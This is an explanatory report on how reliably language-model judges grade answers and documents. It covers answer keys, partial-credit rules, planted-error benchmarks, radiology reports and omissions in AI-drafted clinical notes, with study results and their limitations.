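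A stronger judge may need the extra facts less, but the evidence is weak. The researchers repeated the comparison with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra. On the 285 labelled answers that every grader scored, the two error rates averaged about 5% for judges with only the key and 7% for FactForm, a difference within the margin of error. But Terra declined to grade 8% to 13% of all the answers when given only the key, and the answers it did grade were less disputed. DeepSeek's graders also had nearly equal error rates on those answers. Even a better model that can correctly name Columbus as the largest city in Ohio today will mark that answer wrong if it follows the key as closely as GPT-5 followed false references.

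Error rates also depend on how a study counts answers that the judge declines to grade. In an earlier set of tests, 79% to 89% of the answers a judge said it couldn't decide on were correct, so counting them as wrong would add strict errors (correct answers marked wrong). *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), which used GPT-5-mini to grade SimpleQA, recorded a response as not attempted whenever the grader returned no usable verdict.

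### A campus chatbot and a lenient judge

GPT-5.4 erred in the other direction in *Unjamming Deferrals* (Farinas, Garcia and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, at MacEwan University in Canada, built a chatbot that looks up policy documents to answer students' questions about postponing exams. They wrote 43 test questions with correct answers, and three people scored each of the chatbot's responses from 0 to 2 for correctness. GPT-5.4 scored the responses on the same scale, with three scored examples in its prompt.

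The judge's average score was 1.44 and the raters' was 1.24. The judge's kappa with the raters was only 0.144, using a version that gives partial credit for near misses. This isn't directly comparable with the kappas for two-way verdicts, but the judge matched the raters' median score on just 18 of the 43 responses. The judge must have marked some responses too harshly and others too generously, because if the other 25 scores had all been too high, the averages would have differed by much more than 0.2.

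The most likely reason is that the judge wasn't grading from an answer key. The researchers describe giving it the policy passages that the chatbot had retrieved, but don't mention giving it the correct answers they had written. In a separate check of the search step, the retrieved passages lacked the answer to 4 of the 36 questions that the documents could answer. When the passages lack the answer, the judge can check whether a response agrees with them, but not whether it is correct. When the judge scored only whether the passages supported the responses, its average score was within 0.04 of the raters' average and its kappa was 0.40.

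Correctness was also harder for people to score. Kappa between pairs of raters averaged 0.60 for correctness and 0.87 for support from the passages, and raters often disagreed over whether to score correctness as 1 or 2. So some of the judge's disagreement was over how much credit to give a partly right response.

The judge agreed more closely with the raters on a better version of the chatbot. The first version ran on a compressed copy of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, which is cheaper to host. With the uncompressed model, the judge's kappa for correctness rose to 0.463. The raters' average score rose by 0.19 points but the judge's by only about 0.04, so a university relying on the judge would have missed most of the improvement. These figures are rough because there were only 43 questions. The two versions also ran on different software, so compression may not explain the whole difference.

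### Rules for partial answers, hedges and numbers

Even with a complete key, whether a judge's errors are lenient or strict depends on how its prompt treats partly right answers. Suppose a question asks for the names of Barack Obama's children and the key is "Malia and Sasha". Haas and colleagues' prompt lists the bare answer "Malia" as incorrect, but as not attempted if the response also expresses uncertainty about the other name. The SimpleQA prompt in *Cortex* (2026) marks incomplete answers as incorrect. *Why Don't You Know?* accepts any part of the key on its list questions, which suits them because they ask for only one example. Applying that rule to the Obama question, which asks for both names, would produce lenient errors.

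Grading prompts also differ on how to treat responses that list several possible answers without choosing one. Haas and colleagues count these as not attempted, so that a model gains nothing by listing guesses. *Why Don't You Know?* counts them as incorrect on single-answer questions, unless all the listed answers are right. Two evaluations can therefore give the same responses different scores even if both judges follow their instructions.

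Graders need a rule for how precise a numerical answer must be. The original SimpleQA prompt required a response to be correct to the last significant figure in the key. One question asks how many UN Volunteers served in 2019, and the key is 8,282. The original grader rejected 8,333, though it is off by less than 1%. But when the key was a round number such as "120k", the prompt accepted anything from 115k to 124k. The grader's strictness therefore depended on how many significant figures the key happened to have.

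Haas and colleagues replaced this rule with an acceptable range written into each numeric key that needed one. The range for the UN question is 8,199 to 8,365, so 8,333 is now correct. Their prompt gives the example of a key of 120k with a range of 118k to 122k, which is narrower than before. The change made grading more lenient for exact keys and stricter for some round ones. Overall, it raised the F-score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5 to 58.4 on the 1,073 questions then in the set.

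If a question doesn't specify a unit, a judge may reject a right answer because the answer key gives it in another one. GPT-4o has been strict about units when grading mathematics. To prevent such errors, Wei and colleagues used a ChatGPT model to flag questions that didn't specify units, then sent those questions back for revision. FactForm's prompt instructs the judge to accept the same quantity in other units or formats.

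## Planted errors of four labelled kinds: fabrication, reversed logic, overclaiming and omission

To find out which kinds of mistake a judge misses, which its overall accuracy doesn't show, researchers can plant errors in a text they believe is correct. They change one thing, such as a date or a condition, and check whether the judge flags the error. Because they know where the error is and what kind it is, they can calculate a separate detection rate for each kind.

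The judge can see the altered text alone or beside the intact one. If it sees one text at a time, the test also needs intact texts, since a judge that flags everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Either way, the results depend on the original being correct and the change making it worse. Both conditions need checking, because a language model usually writes the changes.

### The 2024 checklist

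In *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo answer questions and then plant errors in its own answers. Graduate students checked every planted error. The resulting dataset, FBI, has 2,400 altered answers, of which 483 contain factual errors and 516 are harmless rewordings.

The table shows the share of factual errors that GPT-4 Turbo missed as a judge, with the prompt that worked best for each grading method.

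| Planted error | Answer scored alone | Compared with the original | Scored with the original as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related but wrong fact ("electricity" to "magnetism") | 51% | 39% | 1% |
| Wrong name ("Poland" to "London") | 51% | 28% | 9% |
| Wrong number ("1987" to "1887") | 59% | 40% | 8% |
| Negated fact ("will have" to "won't have") | 46% | 27% | 0% |
| Added false fact | 56% | 36% | 3% |
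| Removed fact | 64% | 87% | 52% |
| All factual errors | 54% | 42% | 11% |

The columns aren't strictly comparable because each defines a miss differently. When the judge scored answers alone, it missed an error if it didn't score the altered answer lower than the original. When it compared the two answers, it had to prefer the original in both orders, and a tie counted as a miss. When it had a reference, it missed the error only if it gave the altered answer a perfect 10, which is an easier standard for the judge.

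Other judges of the time did worse than GPT-4 Turbo when scoring one answer at a time. Gemini 1.5 Pro missed 73% of the factual errors, Claude 3 Opus 84% and Llama 3 70B 95%. GPT-4 Turbo's figures may overstate how well it detects errors, because its score also changed for 29% of the harmless rewordings, so some of its detections were probably chance. A detailed scoring guide reduced these false alarms to 4% but raised the share of missed factual errors to 73%.

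### Four kinds of error in 2,092 answers

*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test that sorts errors into four kinds. Its dataset, JudgerEva-Standard, has 2,092 questions from public test sets in six domains: medicine, law, science, school mathematics, logical fallacies and general knowledge. GPT-4o expanded the short multiple-choice answers into explanations of three to five sentences, then wrote a flawed version of each correct answer with one planted error. There are 523 errors of each kind.

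To see how the four kinds differ, suppose this is the correct answer: "Ibuprofen reduces the body's production of prostaglandins, which usually eases a mild headache. People with a stomach ulcer should not take it."

| Kind of error | What changes | Flawed version |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Adds a plausible but unsupported claim | Adds "A 2009 trial in Oslo found that one dose prevents headaches for a week" |
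| Reversed logic | Flips one logical relationship, such as cause and effect | "Easing a mild headache reduces the body's production of prostaglandins" |
| Overclaiming | Turns a qualified statement into an absolute one | "which always eases a mild headache" |
| Omission | Deletes an essential condition | Leaves out the sentence about stomach ulcers |

A separate call to GPT-4o rated how hard each error was to spot, on a scale of 1 to 5. If an error scored below 4, GPT-4o rewrote it, up to three times. For 431 items, no version reached 4. One of the researchers read all 431 and confirmed that each contained the intended error. Leaving these items out changed no result by more than 2.4 points.

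The quality checks Li and colleagues list don't include a person reading the other 1,661 items. So some of GPT-4o's explanations of correct answers may contain mistakes, and a judge that flagged one could lose credit for it.

The seven judges, all released in 2024 or 2025, saw the question and both answers but no reference. The researchers' prompt required them to choose one answer as better overall, meaning "more accurate, complete, and reliable". Each judge graded every pair in both orders. The researchers also made two other versions of each pair, one in more formal language and one in which the flawed answer was about twice as long.

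### Accuracy by kind of error

The figures below for each kind of error come from the plain version of the answers and are averaged over both orders. The last column covers all three versions.

| Judge | Fabrication | Reversed logic | Overclaiming | Omission | All versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80% | 95% | 97% | 94% | 79% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67% | 88% | 94% | 95% | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 99% | 99% | 86% | 97% |
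| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94% | 97% | 99% | 93% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91% | 99% | 99% | 94% | 91% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92% | 98% | 96% | 92% | 90% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81% | 93% | 97% | 95% | 80% |

Of the 28 figures for single kinds of error, 23 are above 90%. Scores this close to the maximum make it hard to tell the judges apart.

GPT-4o came sixth of the seven judges overall, mostly because it did worse when the flawed answers were longer. On the plain answers, it averaged about 92% accuracy across the four kinds of error, the same as Llama 3.3 70B and four points below the best judges. But it chose correctly on both the plain and the lengthened version of a pair only 62% of the time, compared with 93% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

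GPT-4o's other weakness was fabrication, where it chose the wrong answer a fifth of the time. This fits the results on finance questions, where GPT-4o judged poorly without a reference if it couldn't answer the question itself. A judge that lacks the relevant knowledge can't tell an invented trial or mechanism from a real one. GPT-4o-mini, the cheaper version, did even worse on fabrication but about as well as GPT-4o on omission.

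### Two harder subsets

To show differences between the judges more clearly, Li and colleagues also reported results on two harder subsets. Hard-Empirical consists of the 245 items that at least one of the seven judges got wrong when the correct answer came first. For Hard-Constructed, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote 139 pairs, adding a minor flaw to the correct answer and one or two true statements to the flawed one.

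| Judge | Fabrication (Empirical) | Reversed logic (Empirical) | Overclaiming (Empirical) | Omission (Empirical) | Fabrication (Constructed) | Omission (Constructed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.5% | 53.1% | 63.2% | 64.1% | 42.3% | 36.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.5% | 53.1% | 48.7% | 62.8% | 26.9% | 51.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92.4% | 86.7% | 89.5% | 59.2% | 80.8% | 36.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82.2% | 65.6% | 96.1% | 70.5% | 76.9% | 33.3% |
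| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.2% | 78.1% | 90.8% | 61.5% | 66.7% | 38.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.3% | 78.1% | 72.4% | 56.4% | 71.8% | 38.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.2% | 75.0% | 73.7% | 66.7% | 56.4% | 56.7% |

On Hard-Empirical, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate judge overall, at 89.7%, but it caught 59.2% of the omissions, 11 points less than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The subset has only 39 omissions, so the margins of error overlap: 46% to 72% for Sonnet and 56% to 83% for Haiku.

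The researchers built this set from the judges' own mistakes, so it will be hard for those judges, and hardest for the ones that made the most mistakes. GPT-4o-mini got only 12.5% of the fabrications in it right, so its errors must have determined much of the selection. GPT-4o's 40.5% on this set is therefore not an estimate of how often it catches fabrications. Its 80% on the full set is a better estimate, at least for errors of this type and difficulty.

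Li and colleagues answer the circularity objection with Hard-Constructed, which they built without looking at the judges' errors. Sonnet was again the most accurate judge overall, at 76.3%, and again did poorly on omissions, but its gap with Haiku disappeared. The researchers claim more broadly that overall accuracy doesn't predict how well a judge catches omissions. They point out that the two best judges on omissions, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o-mini, were third from last and last overall.

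That evidence is weaker than it looks, because guessing would score 50%. GPT-4o-mini scored 51.7% on omissions and 51.1% overall, so it may have been guessing. The other five judges scored below 50% on omissions, so they chose the answer with the missing condition more often than the correct one, although with 30 omissions only Haiku's score is clearly below chance. This may be because, after the rewriting, the answer with the omission contained extra true information and the other contained a visible flaw. The researchers don't report that a person confirmed the supposedly correct answer was still the better one.

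### Why the best judges of fabrication did worst on omission

On the full set, the judges best at catching fabrications tended to be the worst at catching omissions. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings was −0.86, where 1 means the rankings are identical and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

This number also calls for some caution because there are only seven judges, and six of them scored between 92% and 95% on omissions. With 523 items, each score has a margin of error of about two points, so the order of those six is largely uncertain. Only Sonnet, at 86%, scored clearly lower than the others.

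A preference for longer answers could explain some of the pattern. A judge that favours length would tend to be right about omissions, because deleting a condition shortens the flawed answer, and wrong about fabrications, because adding an invented claim lengthens it. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B were among the best judges of omissions and the worst of fabrications. Lengthened answers also misled these three most often. They judged both the plain and the lengthened version correctly on 51% to 64% of pairs, compared with 82% to 93% for the other four judges.

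Li and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and length can't account for every correct choice. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read 700 of the judges' reasons for correct choices, and it found that 622 identified the planted error. A human reader agreed with it on 92% of a sample of 120, but could see its decisions. So the judges usually gave the right reason, but some of their correct choices on omissions may still have depended on length. If so, they would be worse at noticing a missing condition in a single text of normal length, with no other version to compare it to.

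### GPT-4o as both author and judge

GPT-4o wrote the flawed answers and then judged them, so it might have been more likely to recognise the errors, or more likely to accept them as correct. GPT-4o also chose which errors were subtle enough to keep, so the set may contain more of the errors that it has trouble detecting.

The researchers first reply that GPT-4o had no visible advantage. It came sixth overall and beat the average of the five judges from other companies only on omissions. This is weak evidence, since GPT-4o might have done worse on errors another model wrote.

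A further test of that possibility had all seven judges grade new flawed answers, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote for 200 of the questions, 50 for each kind of error. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 38 points on fabrication, 22 on reversed logic, 17 on overclaiming and 12 on omission. This was not unusual, because every judge's accuracy fell, by an average of about 33 points on fabrication. Sonnet lost the least on fabrication, 22 points, which might mean that it recognised its own errors or only that it is a stronger judge.

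The judges ranked in the same order as before for fabrication (correlation 1.00) and in a similar order for reversed logic (0.91) and overclaiming (0.84). For omission the correlation was only 0.25, although Sonnet again came last. So for the first three kinds, how the judges compare doesn't seem to depend much on which model wrote the errors.

The accuracy figures depend on which model wrote the errors. Claude's errors were much harder to catch than GPT-4o's, although GPT-4o had rated the two sets as almost equally subtle, with averages of 3.82 and 3.88 out of 5. GPT-4o's 80% accuracy on fabrication is for fabrications it wrote itself, which anyone quoting the figure should mention.

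### Choosing between two texts and judging one

In all these tests, the judge saw the intact answer beside the flawed one. This makes omissions much easier to notice, because the missing condition appears in the other answer. A judge that must pick one answer will also often choose correctly when it sees only a slight difference. FBI allowed ties, and GPT-4 Turbo called the two answers equally good in 34 of the 69 pairs where one answer had a fact removed.

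Newer judges also separate answers better when they compare them directly. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 scored responses one at a time from 0 to 100 and gave identical scores to 67% of the possible pairs. When it compared 7,000 pairs directly, it almost always chose one response, although the prompt allowed ties. It chose correctly about 66% of the time when the two responses were close in quality and 94% when they were far apart.

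A judge checking a real document usually has no intact copy to compare it with. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) tested this with lists of acceptable answers, adding two wrong entries to some lists and removing two right ones from others. Three Qwen 2.5 models reviewed each list on its own. They caught 71% to 86% of the wrong entries, but the two smaller models restored only 10% and 15% of the missing ones. The largest restored 37.5%, partly because it suggested so many additions. On intact lists, it proposed an average of 5.5 entries that didn't belong.

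Errors in long documents are even harder to find. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) planted 145 errors in 55 machine-learning papers and had two open-weight models review each paper. One type of overclaim changed "performs comparably to prior methods" to "consistently surpasses all prior methods". One type of reversal changed "accuracy improves with depth" to "accuracy degrades with depth", while the paper's tables still showed the improvement.

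The models caught 12.1% of the errors with an ordinary review prompt and 22.2% with a prompt to check claims against the results and figures. With the ordinary prompt, neither model caught any of the reversed trends. The missing comparison text is only one reason for these low rates. The papers were also long, the models were older than most of those in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, and a review got credit only if it identified both where an error was and what was wrong.

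A single-text test also shows how often a judge flags a text that is fine, which a forced choice between two texts can't show. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (Zhang and Beheshti, 2026) used pairs of clinical notes, one with a planted error and one without. Fifteen models with up to 70 billion parameters judged each note separately. A model got credit for a pair only if it flagged the flawed note and cleared the intact one. Random guessing would earn credit for 25% of pairs.

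Thirteen of the 15 models scored below that level, even though their F1 scores looked moderate. F1 can hide this problem because a model that flags every note gets an F1 of 0.67 on a balanced set without getting any pair right. When a model flagged both notes in a pair, it had usually pointed to the sentence containing the error in the flawed note but failed to distinguish that sentence from its correct version.

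Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method covers only pairwise judging. GPT-4o's 94% on omissions is therefore weak evidence of how often it would notice a missing warning in a single answer. The figures are more useful for ranking judges that will choose the better of two answers.

### False and missing findings in radiology reports

Radiology offers a middle case, in which the judge grades one report against a correct one. Bologna, Wilkens and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation*, had GPT-4.1 plant one, two or three errors in reports on several types of scan. Each altered report contained either false findings or missing ones. For a false finding, GPT-4.1 might add a 1.5 cm liver lesion to the report of a normal abdominal scan. For a missing finding, it removed a finding from the original report.

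A separate call to GPT-4.1 checked that each change was medically plausible, and an expert who read 100 of the altered reports found 6 that weren't. The judges received the original report as a reference and counted the errors of each type.

The judges found most of the false findings, but when a report had more than one missing finding, every judge counted too few. The researchers used Kendall's correlation to measure how well the counts followed the true number of errors, with 1 meaning perfect agreement in order. For GPT-4.1 mini, the correlation was 0.87 to 0.91 for false findings and 0.74 to 0.75 for missing ones, depending on the prompt.

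The judges' input included the missing findings, so a lack of information can't explain the undercount. The judges may have counted several missing findings as one error, or stopped after the first. The prompt also contained a contradictory instruction to evaluate only findings that appear in both reports. That doesn't explain the difference between missing and false findings, because taken literally it would exclude both.

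GPT-4.1 both planted the errors and checked them, but Bologna and colleagues saw no sign that this gave it an advantage as a judge. It is less certain whether results on planted errors carry over to real ones. On chest X-ray reports in which radiologists had marked the existing errors, the judges' error counts correlated with the radiologists' about equally well for false and missing findings (0.52 to 0.59). Most judges counted too many errors in reports with fewer than six and too few in reports with more. In clinical notes, planted errors seem easier to catch than errors curated by physicians. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that one judge scored 0.939 on the former and 0.827 on the latter.

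## Facts missing from clinical notes

An AI scribe is software that transcribes a medical consultation and drafts the clinical note, which the clinician then checks and signs. Some companies also have a language-model judge compare the note with the transcript. If the note leaves out an allergy or a warning, the next clinician may not know about it.

Estimates of how often AI-written clinical notes omit facts vary widely. In three audits by human reviewers, omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), physicians checked 356 of their own AI-drafted notes and reported accidental omissions in 18% of them. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) put 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. They found omissions in 15% of the 565 notes, and omissions made up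 23% of the errors. Part of the variation comes from how strictly reviewers count errors. When Fox and colleagues gave a reviewing model a lenient instruction instead of a strict one, the share of suspected errors it upheld rose from 9% to 79%.

The same team tested whether judges can find omissions in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, published in August 2026.

### Building notes with one known error

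The researchers built 500 pairs of notes, each consisting of an intact note and a copy with one error. None of the consultations involved real patients.

The researchers first had a model read each transcript and list the facts that a complete note would include, with a supporting quote for each. Three more model calls checked the list for unsupported facts, trivia and information from outside the transcript. To test this process, the researchers ran it on consultations they had written themselves. The lists that passed the checks contained 646 of the 650 facts on the researchers' own lists.

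A model then used the list to correct an existing note of the consultation, producing the intact version. The flawed copy adds or changes a statement in 202 pairs and leaves out a fact in the other 298.

Removing a fact completely was difficult because clinical notes repeat information. A finding may appear under the examination and again in the reasoning behind the diagnosis. In the corrected notes, 32% of the facts appeared in more than one place. The researchers made 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact, and a panel of two models rejected 55 of them (44%). The most common reasons were that some trace remained or that the note no longer read naturally. Some targets were also harder to remove cleanly because they combined several facts, such as a patient's whole surgical history.

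The test therefore includes partial removals. Of the 293 omissions in the main results, 150 leave no trace of the fact, 86 leave a fragment of it, and 57 leave a full second mention elsewhere in the note. Two models also graded how much each fact mattered, using written definitions that class a fact as critical if getting it wrong could change the patient's care or create a safety risk.

### Two ways of scoring the judge

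The paired score is the share of pairs in which the judge scores the flawed note lower than the intact one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing would score 0.5. The judge grades each note separately, alongside the transcript, so unlike the judges in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, it can't see the missing fact in the intact note when it grades the flawed one.

In practice, the judge has to flag or pass a single note, with no intact version for comparison. The researchers therefore also report how often the judge flags notes with an omission (the detection rate) and how often it flags intact notes (the false-alarm rate). They consider a judge usable only if its false-alarm rate is 10% or lower.

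### Strong on added errors, near chance on omissions

The main judge was GPT-5.4, with reasoning turned off to keep costs low. The researchers tried eight designs, which differed in three ways. The judge checked either only that the transcript supported the note or also that the note was complete. It gave either a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10, and it graded either once or eight times. The table shows five of the designs.

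| What the judge did | Paired score, added or altered content | Paired score, omissions | Detection of omissions | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checked support, yes or no, once | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Checked support and completeness, yes or no, once | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Checked support, score, once | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Checked support and completeness, score, once | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
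| Checked support and completeness, score, eight times | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

Across all eight designs, the paired score was 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content and 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. None of the designs was usable on single notes. The design that caught 40% of omissions also flagged 32% of intact notes, and the designs that raised fewer flags did so about equally often on flawed and intact notes.

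The best design did better when the fact was completely absent (0.69) than when a full second mention remained (0.53). It also did somewhat better on critical facts (0.68) than on trivial ones (0.57).

The researchers built the pairs with added or altered content earlier and by a different method from most of the omissions, so the two kinds aren't perfectly comparable. When they counted only the newly built omissions, the gap grew slightly.

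Gemini 3.1 Pro showed the same gap on two of the designs, scoring 0.95 and 0.96 on added or altered content but 0.55 and 0.68 on omissions. However, with the better of the two, it caught 20% of omissions with only 2% false alarms, so a judge's performance on single notes depends on the model. Gemini can't run with reasoning turned off, which may explain some of its advantage.

### Why a missing fact is harder to find

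The researchers suggest that omissions are harder for a judge to catch than invented facts because the judge must first work out everything the note should contain. If the note includes an invented dose, the judge can check that dose against the transcript.

Experiments outside medicine support the idea. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave models an original document and a copy with some lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. The documents were poems, number sequences and changes to computer code. GPT-4o's average F1 score was 42%, and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached 71%. When the researchers instead inserted lines into the poems and code changes, the three models they tested scored between 86% and 99.5%.

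Fu and colleagues suggest that models have trouble noticing missing text because attention, the mechanism they use to relate each part of a text to the others, works only on text that is present. Scores rose by 36% on average when the researchers put a marker wherever a line was missing. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because the markers also showed the models where to look. Nobody could add such markers for a judge of clinical notes without already knowing what was missing.

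Larger models may not close the gap between judging answers and listing them. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* tested four sizes of Qwen 2.5 on judging proposed answers and on listing all the acceptable ones themselves. From the smallest model to the largest, the judging score rose from 0.60 to 0.77 and the listing score from 0.26 to 0.48, so the largest model was still worse at listing than the smallest was at judging.

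Physicians, unlike the LLM judges, don't seem to miss omissions more often than factual errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* cites a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, who planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients. The reviewing physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the omissions, and about the same share of the factual errors. The comparison with LLM judges is only suggestive, because the physicians had a different task and no one has tested people on the 500 pairs.

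### Remedies that did not work

Each of the three design choices helped a little. Telling the judge to check completeness raised the paired score on omissions by about 0.05 on average, as did asking for a score instead of a yes or no. Asking eight times and combining the answers added about 0.04. None of these changes made the judge usable on single notes. For example, asking about completeness raised both detection and false alarms.

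The researchers also tried rewording a prompt their company uses, which included an instruction not to treat omissions as errors. Deleting that instruction did not help, but adding one to report important omissions raised detection from 13% to 26%. The false-alarm rate did not increase, but it was already 12%.

They then tried optimising the prompts automatically with a program called GEPA. It runs a prompt on examples, uses a model to rewrite the prompt based on the mistakes, and keeps the versions that score better. In the main test, GEPA chose between prompts using 20 consultations, and the researchers tested the winning prompts on 47 others. One winning prompt had gained 5.2 points on the first set but did 2.3 points worse than the original on the second. Another, written for the best of the eight designs, gained almost nothing. Anyone who tunes a judge's prompt on a small labelled set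 therefore needs separate items to check whether the improvement is real.

Turning on reasoning helped more. With a high reasoning setting, one plain prompt's paired score on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.67. Most current judges reason by default, so the results in the table probably understate what they can do. But scores on added and altered content rose too, and the gap between them and the omission scores didn't close.

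### Checking the note fact by fact

The method that worked best replaces the open question with many narrow ones:

1. A model reads only the transcript and lists the clinically important facts, about 39 per consultation. It never sees the note, so the note can't influence the list.
2. A second model removes unsupported or duplicate facts and grades how much each of the others matters.
3. The judge decides whether each fact on the list is fully present, partly present or absent in the note. A further call takes a second look at those it marked absent.
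4. The system flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

When the system flags a note, it names the missing fact, such as an allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin. A clinician can check a specific missing fact much faster than a low score for the whole note.

The last step matters because one missing fact among 38 barely changes the average. Intact notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and flawed notes contained 92.9%. On a smaller set of notes, a cut-off on the average caught 7.6% of omissions, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6% at the same false-alarm rate.

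A cheaper version does the listing and checking in a single call, using a prompt that GEPA produced in an earlier trial. The prompt did poorly in that trial because the judge couldn't reason before answering, but it became useful with reasoning turned on. The judge scores the note from 0 to 10, and any score below 10 counts as a flag.

| | Best open-question design | Four-step method | Single call |
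|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions caught | 8.3% | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Critical omissions caught | not reported | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| False alarms | 6.5% | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Cost per note | $0.036 | $0.45 | $0.046 per run |
| What a flag contains | a score | the missing fact and its importance | a score |

The single call's detection and false-alarm rates come from a majority vote of three runs, so matching those rates would cost more than the $0.046 for one run. One run alone caught 39% to 41% of omissions, with a false-alarm rate of 6% to 10%.

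The four-step method still misses three quarters of omissions, and the single call misses nearly two thirds. If 15% of notes have an omission, as in the census of commercial scribes, a note that passes the four-step check still has about a 12% chance of containing one. For 57 of the omissions, the missing fact was still stated in full elsewhere in the note. The four-step method caught none of these, and the single call caught 4. These omissions lose the least information, but the remaining mention was usually under a different heading, where a reader might not look for it.

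The four-step method is also poor at finding false statements, because an invented finding doesn't remove any fact from the list. Its paired score on added or altered content was 0.66, compared with 0.98 for the single call, and was lower than the score of any of the eight original designs. It therefore needs a second judge to check for false statements.

Having the list explains only part of the improvement. Giving an ordinary judge the list but still asking for one overall score raised its paired score on omissions from 0.57 to 0.63. Judging each fact separately raised it to 0.79.

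### How far to trust the improvement

The researchers work at Composo, a company that sells tools for evaluating AI, and they designed the four-step method themselves. The method resembles the way they built the test, and both use the same model to list the facts. The method might therefore do well partly because it looks for the kind of facts they removed.

The researchers give three answers to this. First, a simpler fact-by-fact method, with different prompts and another model making the list, had a similar paired score. Second, the listing process recovered nearly all the facts that people had listed for the same consultations. Third, a physician reviewed ten notes on which the four-step method and the best open-question judge disagreed, without knowing which had given which verdict, and agreed with the four-step method every time. But the physician was one of the researchers, and ten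 notes is a small sample. The test pairs, prompts and verdicts are public, so others can check the results.

DeLucia and colleagues (2026) also provide some independent support for the basic finding. They found that language-model judges did little better than chance at telling whether medical chatbot answers were complete, and that changing the prompt mostly changed how often the judges flagged an answer.

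The method also depends on a complete list, because it never checks for a fact that the first step missed. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) shows how a gap in reference material can mislead a judge. The judges checked whether answers cited internet standards that newer documents had replaced. They saw summaries of both documents and, in some runs, a line from a record of replacements. The researchers deleted 24 replacements from this record. Without the record, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each caught 23 of the 24 outdated citations. With the incomplete record, Gemini caught 1 and GPT-5.5 caught 9. Warning the judges that the record might be incomplete raised these counts to 22 and 23, but also brought back false alarms that a correct record had prevented.

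### From planted errors to real notes

The researchers also tried the judges on 261 notes from the commercial scribes. The census had confirmed an omission in 87 of them and found no errors in the other 174. The four-step method flagged 52% of the notes with omissions and 22% of the others, while the single call flagged 85% and 44%.

The flag rates rose because a real note lacks more than one fact. The four-step method marked an average of 2.0 facts as absent per real note, compared with 1.1 in the test pairs. Some of the apparent false alarms are therefore probably omissions that the census missed or excluded as too minor.

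With a new cut-off chosen on these notes, the single call caught 32% of omissions with a 5% false-alarm rate. The best open-question judge caught 30% with a 10% false-alarm rate, so the single call's advantage on real notes was mostly fewer false alarms. Anyone using such a judge would need to set the cut-off on notes from their own scribe, because the single call's false-alarm rate at the original cut-off ranged from 30% to 71% across the three scribe products.

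The census's labels also have limits. Two AI models decided which suspected errors to count, and Fox and colleagues asked two clinicians to check samples of the models' decisions. The clinicians upheld 32 of the 33 errors that the models had confirmed, but they also judged all 13 suspected errors that the models had rejected to be real. The samples included no known false alarms, so the check can't show whether the clinicians would have rejected one.

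Added and altered statements were also easier to catch when the researchers had planted them. The best open-question judge had a paired score of 0.939 on planted errors and 0.827 on physician-curated ones. Part of this drop may be due to missing transcripts, because the physician-curated errors come from MEDEC, a set of clinical texts without transcripts, and the judge had to rely on its own medical knowledge. MEDEC also contains no omissions, so the omission results have no similar outside check.

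### Faulty reference notes

A simpler way to test a scribe would be to compare its notes with those clinicians wrote for the same consultations. Two public datasets include such notes, and the researchers had a model compare 98 of them with the consultation transcripts. The model found at least one material discrepancy in every note, meaning one that could change how a reader understood the patient or managed their care. It found an average of 10.7 per note in the British dataset and 7.1 in the American one.

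Missing facts were the most common problem. The others were plain mistakes and guesses recorded as certainties. For example, one clinician told a patient "i think you've got a little contusion", and the note recorded a definite diagnosis.

The 100% figure depends on a strict standard and on a single model's reading of each note. The British notes are also brief by design, so more facts count as missing. Even if the model overcounted by half, the average note would still have several material discrepancies.

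A judge that treats a clinician's incomplete note as the correct answer may penalise a scribe for recording something the clinician left out, as happened with the human-written news summaries in Kumar and colleagues' test. It will also miss anything that both notes omit.

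## Fourteen judges on feedback about faulty programs: agreeable judges, panels and vetoes

A judge that passes most notes with a missing fact has low specificity. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), a study from the National University of Singapore, found the same weakness in models that graded feedback on faulty computer programs. The study then tested whether combining the verdicts of 14 judges would correct the problem.

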